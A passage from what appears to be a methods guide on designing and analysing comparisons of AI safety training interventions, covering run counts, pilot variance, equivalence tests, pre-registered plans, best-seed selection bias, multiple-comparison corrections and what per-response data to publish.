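|---|---|---|
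| 200 | 17 | $850 |
| 400 | 10 | $520 |
| 1,000 | 7 | $406 |
| 1,600 | 7 | $448 |
| 4,000 | 6 | $528 |

The cost changes little between 1,000 and 1,600 prompts, so rough estimates of the variances are enough to choose well. Using too few prompts raises the cost more here than using too many. Even with unlimited prompts, a team would need at least six runs.

### When to collect several responses per prompt

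If new prompts are as easy to obtain as new responses, adding prompts is better than collecting more responses to the same prompts. A new prompt reduces response noise just as much as a repeated response does, and it also averages out the arm-by-prompt and run-by-prompt effects. In the example with 400 prompts, collecting eight responses to each prompt reduces the required runs per arm from 10 to 9. Doubling the prompts to 800, with one response each, reduces them to 8 and uses a quarter as many responses per run.

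Repeated responses are worthwhile when good prompts are scarce or expensive, or when the claim is about particular prompts. They help most when response noise is much larger than the other differences between prompts. For example, in Wang's two training runs on programming tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from response noise. Averaging 36 responses per task would make the two equal and reduce the total standard error to √2/6, or 0.24, of the original standard error from response noise. The smallest detectable difference would also fall to about a quarter of its original size. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that averaging lowers the smallest detectable difference between a typical pair of models from 8 points to between 2 and 4. These gains apply only to a comparison of finished models, because extra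 responses do not reduce the variation between training runs.

Sampling can also cost more than training. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) estimates that sampling its answers to school mathematics problems took at least 81,000 hours on A100 processors. At November 2025 prices, which started at $1.39 an hour, that time would cost more than $112,000, enough for over 2,000 of the fine-tuning runs above.

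### How little a pilot reveals

All these calculations need a run standard deviation. The obvious way to estimate it is a pilot study with a few runs, but the estimate can be rough. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three training runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on Greek reasoning questions. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

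The paper's estimate of about 11 seeds per arm for a 6.3-point effect assumes 90% power and a true standard deviation between seeds of 4.4 points. The two ends of that standard deviation's interval give 3 and about 400 seeds per arm. Even at 4.4, detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40 seeds per arm, and 11 was already beyond the team's budget. The runs may also not be normally distributed, since two nearly agreed and the third collapsed. The collapsed run failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

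A pilot with three runs in each arm is better, because it gives four degrees of freedom instead of two. If the pilot's estimate of the standard deviation between runs is the assumed 3 points, the 95% interval for the true value is 1.8 to 8.6 points. With 400 prompts, the comparison could then need anywhere from 5 to 63 runs per arm.

Knopov and Shvai tested what happens when teams rely on a pilot's estimate to choose the number of runs. They used a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers, trained the same way with different seeds. In each simulated study, they drew a pilot of five runs per arm, calculated the number of runs needed for 80% power, and drew that many fresh runs for the main test of whether the two arms were equally accurate. The test succeeded in only 60% or 66% of studies, depending on how strict it was. Two thirds of the pilots had led to too few runs.

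One reason is that an estimated variance falls below the true value more often than above it. The other is that the bad runs, which contributed much of the variance, were rare. A pilot of ten runs contains none of the worst 5% of seeds about 60% of the time.

Planning with an upper bound on the variance helps with both problems. When Knopov and Shvai repeated the test with the upper 80% confidence bound of the pilot variance, the success rates rose to 78% and 80%. The average total number of runs, including the pilot, rose from 77 to 121 in the stricter test and from 34 to 50 in the other. In the running example, the upper 80% bound from a pilot with three runs per arm is 4.7 points, which raises the plan from 10 runs per arm to 20.

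A team can lower that bound without planning less cautiously by pooling the variance from earlier, similar runs. With three runs in each of six conditions, the pilot has 12 degrees of freedom, the bound falls to 3.7 points and the number of planned runs falls to 14. But the earlier runs have to be similar in the outcome measured as well as in the training. Knopov and Shvai compared 25 BERT models on three language tests after the same kind of fine-tuning. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points on one test, 0.5 on another and 6.1 on the third. A plan for the third test based on the first test's variance would have included far too few runs.

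A pilot can also find no variation because of a software error. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, one model trained by direct preference optimisation scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds because the seed setting was not reaching the training code. After the team fixed the error and retrained, this method had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the largest of the five methods tested at that model size. A team should check that the weights from repeated runs differ before counting the runs as independent.

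### Cheaper stand-ins for retraining

Some researchers try to estimate variation between runs without repeating a whole run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes retraining large language models with new seeds as too expensive and proposes measuring how much the score varies between the last few checkpoints of one run. This takes little extra compute because those checkpoints already exist. However, since they all come from one run, a team using this method should first check, on models it can retrain, that variation between checkpoints is similar to variation between runs on its own safety test.

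*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three runs that started from the same model, 90% of the way through pretraining, and completed the last 10% with different text. Their average scores on ten tests were 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%. The small spread suggests that the choice of text in this final stretch has little effect on the average score, but it cannot show how much the score would change if training started over from the beginning.

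Fixing either the initial weights or the data order seems to make training runs only slightly more alike, so a team gains little precision by doing so. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the prediction error was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Each figure comes from five runs, which is too few to rank the three.

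### Runs that fail

Rare bad runs occur in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning, and averages and standard deviations can hide them. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new pretraining runs of small language models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes. Most of the runs trained similarly, but the team also identified outliers.

For a safety intervention, the frequency of failures may matter more than the average result. If one run in 20 produced a very unsafe model, a team would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the team sees no failures in ten runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 26%. No affordable comparison of averages will show how often such failures occur, so a developer that will release a single model should test that model thoroughly instead of relying on results from other runs of the same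 training procedure.

### Showing that an intervention does no harm

In papers on safety interventions, researchers usually also claim that the intervention does not make the model less useful. They often support this by reporting that the difference in usefulness is not statistically significant. This is weak evidence because a small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two procedures.

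Suppose the team in the example also sends 400 harmless requests to its six models. The baseline models wrongly refuse 6% of them on average and the intervention models 7%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs in each arm. The 1-point difference has a p-value of 0.57, but its 90% interval runs from −2.5 to +4.5 points, so the data are compatible both with no increase and with one large enough to annoy many users.

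An equivalence test assumes that the arms differ by enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The team first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference it will treat as too small to matter. It then tests two hypotheses, that the true difference is at or above the positive margin and that it is at or below the negative margin. If it can reject both at the 5% level, it declares the arms equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between the two margins. With a margin of 3 points, the results from the six models fail the test. If 12 runs per arm had given the same averages and spread, the interval would be −0.4 to +2.4 and the arms would pass.

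An effect can be statistically significant and still be small enough to pass an equivalence test. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates for fine-tuning 25 BERT models on a test of logical inference. One setting was better by 0.40 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. That interval excludes zero but lies entirely within a margin of 1 point.

For two arms with no true difference, Knopov and Shvai give the number of runs per arm needed for 80% power as

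runs per arm ≥ 2s²(1.645 + 1.282)²/δ²

where s is the standard deviation between the runs' scores and δ is the margin. The sum in brackets is larger than the 2.80 used to detect a difference, because the estimate has to stay clear of two limits. They recommend replacing the normal values with those of the t distribution, and using at least five runs whenever the formula gives fewer. The table applies this version to a run standard deviation of 3 points.

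| Margin (points) | Runs per arm if the true difference is 0 | Runs per arm if it is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 18 | 29 |
| 2 | 40 | 113 |

A narrow margin requires many training runs, and the number rises steeply if the intervention does slight harm. A team that only wants to rule out harm can save some runs by testing one side. If there is no true difference, showing that wrongful refusals rise by less than 3 points takes 14 runs per arm instead of 18.

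The formula came out of an inconclusive experiment in which Knopov compared two methods of training an image model, with two runs each, and found a difference of 0.0056 in AUROC. The equivalence margin was 0.01, because a smaller gain would not have justified the more complicated method. The 90% interval ran from −0.032 to +0.043, nearly four times as wide as the permitted range of −0.01 to +0.01. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that a study of this size had about a 3% chance of showing that the methods were equivalent. Establishing equivalence would have taken 12 runs per method if the methods were exactly equal, and about 42 if the true difference was the observed 0.0056. These counts are rough because they rest on a standard deviation from only two runs per method.

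When all runs are scored on the same prompts, s should be the observed spread between the runs' scores, with nothing added for the choice of prompts. Adding a term for that choice would have raised the number of runs needed on one of the language tests from 5 to 20. Leaving it out limits the conclusion to those prompts, and extending the conclusion to the wider population of prompts requires adding the arm-by-prompt variance to the interval.

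A team that has not chosen a margin can still report the largest effect consistent with its data. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, tested whether keeping groups of rows in a model's weight matrices at right angles improves pretraining. With groups of eight rows and three paired seeds, the average loss was slightly worse than with a simpler method at every training length. Their 95% intervals ruled out an improvement of more than 0.0049 after the shortest training and more than 0.0003 after the longest. The simpler method had improved on a standard optimiser by 0.013 to 0.018, so these bounds are tight enough to support their conclusion that the constraint adds little or nothing.

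### The objection that repeated training costs too much

For pretraining, this objection is serious. Each pretraining run in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* took six to seven days on 32 H100 processors, or about 5,000 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, seven runs in each of two arms would cost roughly $210,000, even though the model has only 1.7 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tests removing dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, did all its pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract. The main run of the 70-billion-parameter model in *Apertus* (2025) took around 6 million GPU-hours, which is too much computation to repeat seven times just to narrow an interval. Hu and colleagues note that repeated seeds are uncommon in pretraining comparisons even at 1 to 8 billion parameters.

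The objection is much weaker for fine-tuning, the stage at which most safety interventions are applied. Fourteen fine-tuning runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model would take 224 GPU-hours, less than 5% of the GPU-hours for one pretraining run. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* trained ten 7-billion-parameter models in 58 GPU-hours by updating only a small set of added weights. Fraser and colleagues produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints for what they call initial experiments.

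A team can therefore often repeat only the stage where its intervention acts. This also works for some changes to pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* adds reflections on harmful text to the training data. One version of its method changes only the final stage of pretraining, so it can share all earlier training with the baseline. The compute saved can go toward better controls. Lu and colleagues, who also branched a single pretraining run near its end, noticed that their safety text was so short that training had repeated it more than twice. They trained another branch on one pass through the text, repeated the later stages with three seeds, and found that a single pass gave most of the protection.

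A team that repeats only one stage of training may leave out the stage that varies most. In Chang and colleagues' models, the base model accounted for more of the variance in jailbreak rates than the post-training seed did. Knopov and Shvai found the reverse in 125 fine-tuned BERT models, where the pretraining seed explained at most 38% of the variance between runs on any of three tests. There is no general rule for which stage a team can safely leave out, and a study with one base model cannot show how the intervention would work on another.

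Pairing the arms can reduce the number of runs needed. If the arms share base checkpoints, as in the earlier example, the run term falls from 18/S to 6/S, and detecting 5 points with 400 prompts takes 7 or 8 pairs instead of 11 runs per arm, after allowing for the t distribution. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) matched its arms by seed and shows the benefit. The baseline's average scores with three seeds were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, while the gains from first training on artificial bracket sequences varied less, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a grammar test in the same study, though, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Matching by seed can even increase the number of runs needed. For two comparisons of image classifiers, Knopov and Shvai calculated that a paired design would need 18 and 14 pairs, compared with 14 and 10 runs per arm without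 pairing, because the matched runs happened to be negatively correlated.

Smaller models take less compute to train repeatedly, but the reduction is less than proportional to their size. According to *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), pretraining took 5,700 A100-hours for a model with a billion parameters and 320 for one with 14 million, so a model 70 times smaller took about 18 times less compute. A larger problem is that results may change with model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* found that the ranking of post-training methods reversed between small and large models. The variance between seeds may also differ with size. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly across eight seeds on some tests and little on others, and much of the variation remained when only the initial weights changed. Repeated small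 runs can show whether an effect is reproducible at that size, but a larger model still needs its own test.

Some teams repeat training for only a few of their conditions. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how unsafe training images affect image generators, pretrained one model for most of its seven main conditions and added four seeds to two of them. The repeated conditions give a pooled run variance with eight degrees of freedom, which researchers can apply to the other conditions if they assume that all conditions vary equally. The resulting intervals account for variation between runs, but they are wide. With a pooled run standard deviation of 3 points, the interval for a difference between two single runs would extend 9.8 points to either side, before accounting for variation across prompts.

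A team that cannot pay for repeated training runs can limit its claims to the models it trained. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025), which compares three optimisation methods, reports no statistical tests or intervals because repeating the runs was too expensive. An interval over test items would still have been valid for the finished models, but it would not have supported conclusions about the training methods, which are the main purpose of such a paper.

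## What to fix before the results are seen

Even a team with enough training runs has many choices to make in analysing them. The seven analyses compared earlier used the same six models, yet their results ranged from a clear reduction in harmful responses (−7.9 to −2.1 points) to an uncertain one (−12.2 to +2.2). A team that picks its analysis after seeing the results can therefore pick its conclusion, perhaps without noticing. A pre-specified plan, which is a dated record of the question, design and analysis made before the team sees the results, prevents this.

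### What the plan contains

| Item | What to record | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Checkpoint-level or procedure-level | Using results for particular models to support a claim about a method |
| Training stages and pairing | The stages each run repeats, and any base checkpoints the arms share | Counting copies of one base model as independent runs |
| Number of runs | The seeds, and the rule for adding more | Training until the result is significant |
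| Failed runs | What counts as a failure, and whether to restart, replace or keep the run | Dropping runs that weaken the result |
| Tuning and checkpoint selection | The runs and prompts used, and the number of tries for each arm | Choosing settings or checkpoints that were lucky in the test |
| Prompts | The population, the families and any named subsets | Reporting the subset with the largest effect |
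| Responses | The number per prompt and the sampling settings | Counting repeated responses as extra prompts |
| Judge | The model, version, instructions and cut-off, and what happens to missing labels | Choosing the judge or cut-off that favours the intervention |
| Primary contrast | One comparison, with its exact formula | Presenting the most favourable of several comparisons as the main one |
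| Interval | The method and the sources of variation it includes | Choosing the narrowest interval |
| Other contrasts | A list, and the correction for testing several | Mistaking one lucky result among many for a discovery |
| Decision rule | The conclusion that each possible result would support | Treating every result as support |
| Deviations | The date of each change and what the team knew by then | Presenting a later decision as part of the original plan |

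Tuning must use different data from the test. Bonás and colleagues split their 108 scenarios into 35 for building the interventions, 16 for choosing a layer of the model, 17 for choosing the strength of the intervention and 40 for the final test, and they kept related scenarios in the same set. Tuning and testing should also use different training seeds. If a team tries ten learning rates and keeps the best, part of that rate's advantage may come from its seed, so the team should train the chosen setting again with new seeds. The team should also try as many settings for the baseline as for the intervention. Otherwise, part of the difference between them may come from the extra tuning.

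A collapsed run can score as perfectly safe, because a model that produces nonsense gives no harmful answers. The plan should therefore define collapse by something other than the harmful-response rate, such as failure to answer simple harmless requests. In the worked case, the three intervention runs had harmful-response rates of 18%, 15% and 12%. If the team found a reason to discard the first run after seeing these results, the estimated effect would grow from −5 to −6.5 points.

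Liu and Tan (2026), in *TypedCSIP*, set rules for handling failed runs when training a classifier that detects conflicts between Chinese laws. After a hardware or memory fault, the run was restarted with the same seed, up to twice. After a training failure, the next seed on a reserve list replaced the failed one. A program applied both rules, and the person supervising the runs could not see any scores. Replacing failed runs keeps the sample size constant, but it limits the conclusion to runs that train successfully. An intervention that made half of all runs fail could still pass, so the team should report the number of replacements.

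Judges can also fail to label a response, for example when a judge model declines to assess sensitive content. Bonás and colleagues kept the unlabeled responses in their records and did not count them as safe.

A good way to check the decision rule is to write in advance the sentence that would report each possible outcome. If all the sentences support the hypothesis, the study cannot count against it. The plan for *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) included these sentences, written before the team ran any model on a test item.

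*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) came close to this mistake. It tested whether language models invent more citations when a prompt asks for sources. Longer answers have room for more citations, so the study also used prompts that asked only for a long answer, and planned to compare the two kinds of prompt. The plan explained how to interpret a difference of at least +5 percentage points or one within 5 points of zero, but not one of −5 points or lower.

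Early data from another model then suggested that the difference might be negative. Naboulsi drafted an amendment under which none of the three outcomes would count against the hypothesis. Reviewers caught this, and the final version counted a difference of −5 points or lower as evidence against the hypothesis. The amendment also had to specify the formula for the difference, because two reasonable calculations on the early data gave about −2 and −7 points, which would have led to different conclusions.

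### Adding runs until the result is significant

Suppose the intervention has no effect. The team trains three runs per arm and tests the difference at the 5% level. If the result is not significant, it trains three more per arm and tests all the runs together. It repeats this until a result is significant or it reaches its limit. The table gives the chance of a false positive, assuming normally distributed scores with a known standard deviation.

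| Maximum number of tests | Maximum runs per arm | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 6 | 8% |
| 3 | 9 | 11% |
| 5 | 15 | 14% |
| 10 | 30 | 19% |

Each test alone has a 5% false-positive rate, but the team stops at the first significant result, so every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The overall rate rises by less than 5 percentage points per test because each test includes the earlier runs. With no limit on the number of runs, the team is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if the intervention has no effect. Even a single extension of three runs per arm, added only when the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.20, raises the false-positive rate to about 7%.

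*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns about the same problem in automated research, where an AI system may decide after every experiment whether to continue. Naboulsi's study shows how much an early result can change. The judge model's behaviour shifted partway through the study, and Naboulsi tested whether the shift affected some kinds of prompt more than others. The p-value was 0.04 with 18,364 responses in the analysis and 0.12 once judging was complete.

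The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs in advance. Liu and Tan registered 18 seeds per arm with the Open Science Framework, a public registry that records when researchers file a plan, and ruled out adding more. They also generated the seeds from the digital fingerprint of an earlier plan instead of choosing them. The plan for *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a comparison of two kinds of neural network in a simulated game, fixed 30 seeds before any run started. Three were pilot seeds, and a random-number generator supplied the other 27. A stricter plan would leave out the pilot seeds, because their results may have influenced the design.

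A team that may want to stop early can plan its interim tests and use a stricter significance threshold for each. The standard methods come from clinical trials, and *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, cites several. Pocock's method (1977) keeps the total false-positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below 0.029 at each test if two are planned, or below 0.016 if five are. O'Brien and Fleming's method (1979) uses very strict thresholds in the first tests and one close to 0.05 in the last.

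Partway through the experiment, the team can also use the spread within each arm to recalculate how many runs it needs. This changes the false-positive rate only slightly if nobody looks at the difference between the arms.

### Reporting the best seeds

Selecting runs after seeing their scores can do more damage than repeated testing. Suppose again that the intervention has no effect. The team trains ten intervention runs, reports the three safest and compares them with three baseline runs. All orders of the 13 runs are equally likely, so the chance that the three safest are all intervention runs is

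10/13 × 9/12 × 8/11 = 42%

If the intervention had no effect and three runs per arm were compared without selecting runs, all three intervention runs would be safer than all three baseline runs only 5% of the time. With the variation assumed in the running example, the three selected runs would have an average harmful-response rate about 3.6 points below their arm's true average. The gap would still be 3.2 points with unlimited prompts, because most of it comes from real differences between the models.

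*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) tested this strategy on real training runs. Differentially private training adds random noise to protect the privacy of the people whose data the model learns from. The team fine-tuned an image classifier 500 times at each of several noise levels, changing only the seed. They then drew ten runs at random, labeled the best three the "proposed method" and compared them with three randomly drawn "baseline" runs.

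In 1,000 repetitions at each noise level, a paired t test showed a significant difference 141 to 191 times, compared with about 50 expected without selection. Under a common informal rule, which requires the two averages to differ by more than the sum of their standard deviations, the proposed method counted as better 345 to 402 times. The t test did better partly because it requires very strong evidence when there are only three pairs.

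Large test sets do not always prevent the bias that comes from reporting the best seed. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, studied simpler models on 2,047 tabular datasets. Reporting the best seed inflated the score in 92% of them, but the inflation vanished once datasets reached about 5,000 rows, and Roth attributes most of it to noise. Harmful-response rates would still be biased on a large test set if retrained language models really differ in safety, as they did in Chang and colleagues' experiment.

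A developer can still pick the best seed for a product, as long as it tests the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts, but the result of that test does not support a claim about the training method.

### More than one contrast

A single primary contrast needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If the team tests several contrasts and would report any significant one, the chance of at least one false positive rises. With four independent tests at the 5% level, that chance is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

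Suppose the team in the running example tests the intervention separately on four topics. Holm's method keeps the chance of at least one false positive across the four tests at 5% or less. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and finally 0.05. It stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

| Topic | p-value | Threshold | Significant |
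|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Weapons | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Misinformation | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| Copyright | 0.040 | Not reached | No |

Copyright is not significant even though its p-value is below 0.05, because the procedure stopped at misinformation. The correction must cover every contrast the team tested, including any left out of the paper. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied this rule to nine language models ranked by their scores on a general-knowledge test. The ranking has eight gaps between neighbours, but it implies comparisons between all 36 pairs of models. After a Holm correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps were not significant.

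With few runs, correcting for multiple comparisons can make a significant result impossible. *USB Gym* (Intharah, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of guiding a simulated ultrasound probe on six patients. With six patients, as with six pairs of training runs, a sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 0.031, but Holm's method requires the smaller of two p-values to be at most 0.025. Seven pairs would be enough to make a significant result possible with two or three contrasts.

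The rule for combining tests also matters. A team that claims its intervention makes a model safer without making it less useful needs both tests to succeed, so it can run each at the 5% level without a correction. It would need a correction if success on either test were enough. An early draft of Naboulsi's plan allowed reporting whichever of two versions of the main analysis was significant, which could have raised the false-positive rate to about 9.75%. The registered plan required both versions to be significant.

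### A model plan

The following plan for the running example uses 11 runs per arm, the number calculated earlier for 400 prompts.

> The claim is that adding intervention X to post-training lowers the average harmful-response rate of base model M across new runs and new prompts. Each arm has 11 unpaired post-training runs, with seeds 1–11 for the baseline and 12–22 for the intervention. The team will add no runs. Runs interrupted by hardware faults restart with the same seed, and all completed runs count, even collapsed ones. The team tuned each arm with six tries, using other seeds and prompts. The team will test only final checkpoints. The 400 prompts come from 400 randomly drawn templates in collection C. Each checkpoint gives one response per prompt at temperature 1. Judge J, version 2, labels each response harmful or safe. If it fails to label a response, people who do not know which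 arm the response came from will label it. The primary contrast is the intervention rate minus the baseline rate. The result supports the claim only if a 95% t interval with prompt variance added lies entirely below zero. All other analyses are exploratory. The team will date and publish any changes.

The claim covers only base model M because every run starts from it. If collapsed runs stay in the main analysis, the estimate describes what another team would get from the procedure, including its failures. The original team can still report how the result changes without the collapsed runs.

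### How plans have worked in practice

Liu and Tan planned to claim an improvement in classification only if the average gain was at least 0.8 points and the 95% intervals from both a bootstrap of seeds and a t test lay above zero. The gain was 0.92 points with one base model and 1.29 with another, and both results met all three conditions.

This was their second plan. The first, registered a day earlier, tested a simpler version of the method with nine seeds, and the result narrowly failed the same rule. They then changed the method, doubled the number of seeds and registered again. When they later trained the simpler version with the 18 new seeds, it gained 1.14 points on the first base model, more than the revised version did. So the improvement did not depend on the revision, and the first test may have failed partly because it had too few seeds.

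The second test was sound in itself, because it used new seeds. But a team that registers a new test after each failure gets another chance of a false positive with each test, just like a team that keeps adding runs. Readers can allow for this only if the team discloses its failures, as Liu and Tan did. Both of their intervals also treat the 696 test items as fixed, so the registered rule did not cover uncertainty about results on other laws.

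Naboulsi's study changed much more after registration. It has 14 dated amendments, and a table records what evidence Naboulsi had when writing each one. The last, from 1 October 2026, replaced the planned bootstrap intervals with intervals based on standard errors. The 10,000 planned resamples would have taken about 19,200 hours of processor time, because each one required refitting a large statistical model. The results for the first 12 models were already known, but the registered decisions used p-values and estimates that did not depend on the bootstrap, so the change could do little to favour a conclusion.

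A second departure from the plan was more serious. The plan listed 23 models, which gave an estimated 97.5% chance (the power) of detecting the main predicted effect, that further training raises fabrication most for questions about obscure sources. Naboulsi ran only 12 models, which reduced the power to 73%, and noticed this only after the test had found no significant effect. Naboulsi then added three more models from the original list, with a written rule to stop when power reached 80%, whatever the result. With 15 models the power was 83%, and the effect was still not significant.

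A rule based on power is much safer than one based on significance, but the decision to continue still came after a disappointing result, so publishing both analyses was right. Two other hypotheses remain untested, one about closed commercial models and one about detecting fabrication from the internal activations of a 70-billion-parameter model.

The plan was most useful when the measurements went wrong. It required an amendment if more than 8% of the citations that a database check had accepted as real were fabricated. A blind check by hand found that 8 of 20 were, so Naboulsi had a judge model review 6,852 of the accepted citations. In the comparison that controlled for answer length, asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 12.6 points with the original labels and 28.4 with the corrected ones. Naboulsi reported both, so readers can see that the correction changes the size of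 the effect but not its direction.

A team can also pre-specify the wrong interval. Intharah and colleagues trained probe controllers with several rewards and three seeds per reward. A reward based on image similarity reduced the final position error by 0.047 mm, from about 12 mm. Their pre-specified interval over patients and seeds excluded zero, but a crossed interval they calculated afterwards included it.

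Following their rules, they adopted the new reward and tested it on scans from 20 new patients. The error was 0.26 mm lower than with their original system, but the crossed interval again included zero. They then retrained with the original reward, using the same procedure and seeds as for the new one, and the error was 0.04 mm lower than with the new reward. The apparent gain therefore probably came from the particular training runs.

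The interval for their main results had a similar problem. It came from resampling only six patients, and in a later simulation their decision rule gave false positives in 11% to 16% of studies. A team can run this kind of simulation before finalizing its plan by generating data with no effect and counting how often the interval excludes zero. If the team later finds that the method was wrong, it should report both the planned interval and the better one, and explain why they differ.

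The date on a plan is more convincing when someone outside the team can confirm it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) kept its plan in a private repository and published a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. A reader with a copy of the plan can use the hash to check that it is unchanged, but the paper acknowledges that no independent party recorded when the team froze it. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of 32 pretraining runs, ties its plan to a dated version in a public repository and states that the team fixed the plan before any of the runs it would test existed. A registry gives the strongest evidence of the date because the researchers do not control its records.

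### Objections to planning in advance

The plan only has to cover the final comparison, so it can leave out the exploratory work that some researchers worry it would slow down. Researchers often discover a promising intervention by trying many variations and following up on surprises, and they could not list those steps beforehand. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) includes both planned and exploratory work. It separates predictions made before scoring from exploratory analyses and from claims that its team formulated after seeing the results, and it lists every registered prediction that failed. Planning can also take little time, as Liu and Tan's one-day gap between plans suggests.

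The objection is stronger when a team can do only one set of runs, because it can't explore first and test on fresh models later. It has to either write the plan before the first run or call its findings exploratory and leave the test to others.

Nobody can foresee every training failure, but a plan can set rules for broad types of failure, as Liu and Tan's did, and require a dated amendment for anything else. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had a rule never to edit a locked plan, even after finding a real flaw, and the original remained the reference for the experiments run under it. Readers can then compare the plan with what happened. Fourteen amendments take time to read, but without them readers could not tell that the study had changed.

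### Official guidance

Recent official guidance is mainly about testing finished models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The guide's voluntary practices cover benchmark testing of language models, not comparing training methods.

A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), deals more directly with uncertainty. It reports tests of 22 commercial models on three benchmarks and recommends mixed-effects models for estimating performance on the wider population of questions, which helps with the prompt side of a comparison. But the team had access only to finished models, through their developers' online services, so it could not measure how much any model would change if its developer retrained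 it.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July that does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of a model's safeguards, even automated refusal tests, so it does not apply to the kind of comparison in the running example.

The paper checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, comes closer. In it, NeurIPS asks authors to report error bars and state which sources of variation the bars capture, such as the data split or the initial weights. The checklist sets no minimum number of training runs, so an author could satisfy it with a prompt interval from one run per arm, provided the author states clearly what the interval covers.

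### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is a table with one row for every response. Chandrahas's software uses columns for the test item, model, score, subset and response number. Those columns are enough to compare finished models, but a comparison of training methods also needs columns for the arm, base checkpoint and training run. The following rows show the format.

| Arm | Base | Run | Prompt | Family | Response | Judge | Score | Label |
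|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | M | 1 | 017 | 017 | 1 | J, version 2 | 0.91 | Harmful |
| Baseline | M | 2 | 017 | 017 | 1 | J, version 2 | 0.12 | Safe |
| Intervention | M | 12 | 017 | 017 | 1 | J, version 2 | 0.08 | Safe |
| Intervention | M | 13 | 017 | 017 | 1 | J, version 2 | – | Missing |

The model plan would produce a small file of 8,800 rows. Other researchers could use it to calculate the prompt interval, the t interval over runs or the crossed bootstrap. They could also try another cut-off or check the results for a single topic, none of which they could do with averages alone. Chandrahas had only each model's overall score, and so had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions, which lost the precision of pairing.

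The file should include failed runs and missing labels, with the reason for each. A second file can list the training seed, settings and software version for every run. If possible, the team should also publish the judge's labels for each prompt and the model weights, which Chang and colleagues released for their safety-trained models.

Some of the text may be unsuitable for publication, because harmful answers can contain dangerous instructions and future models may train on published test questions. Naboulsi released two sets of 50 questions out of 900 and replaced text from the other questions wherever it appeared in the models' responses. Other researchers can still reproduce the main analyses, which use the labels and length of each response rather than its wording. A safety team can likewise publish the identifiers, families and labels for all its prompts and give the full text only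 to researchers who need to check the judge.
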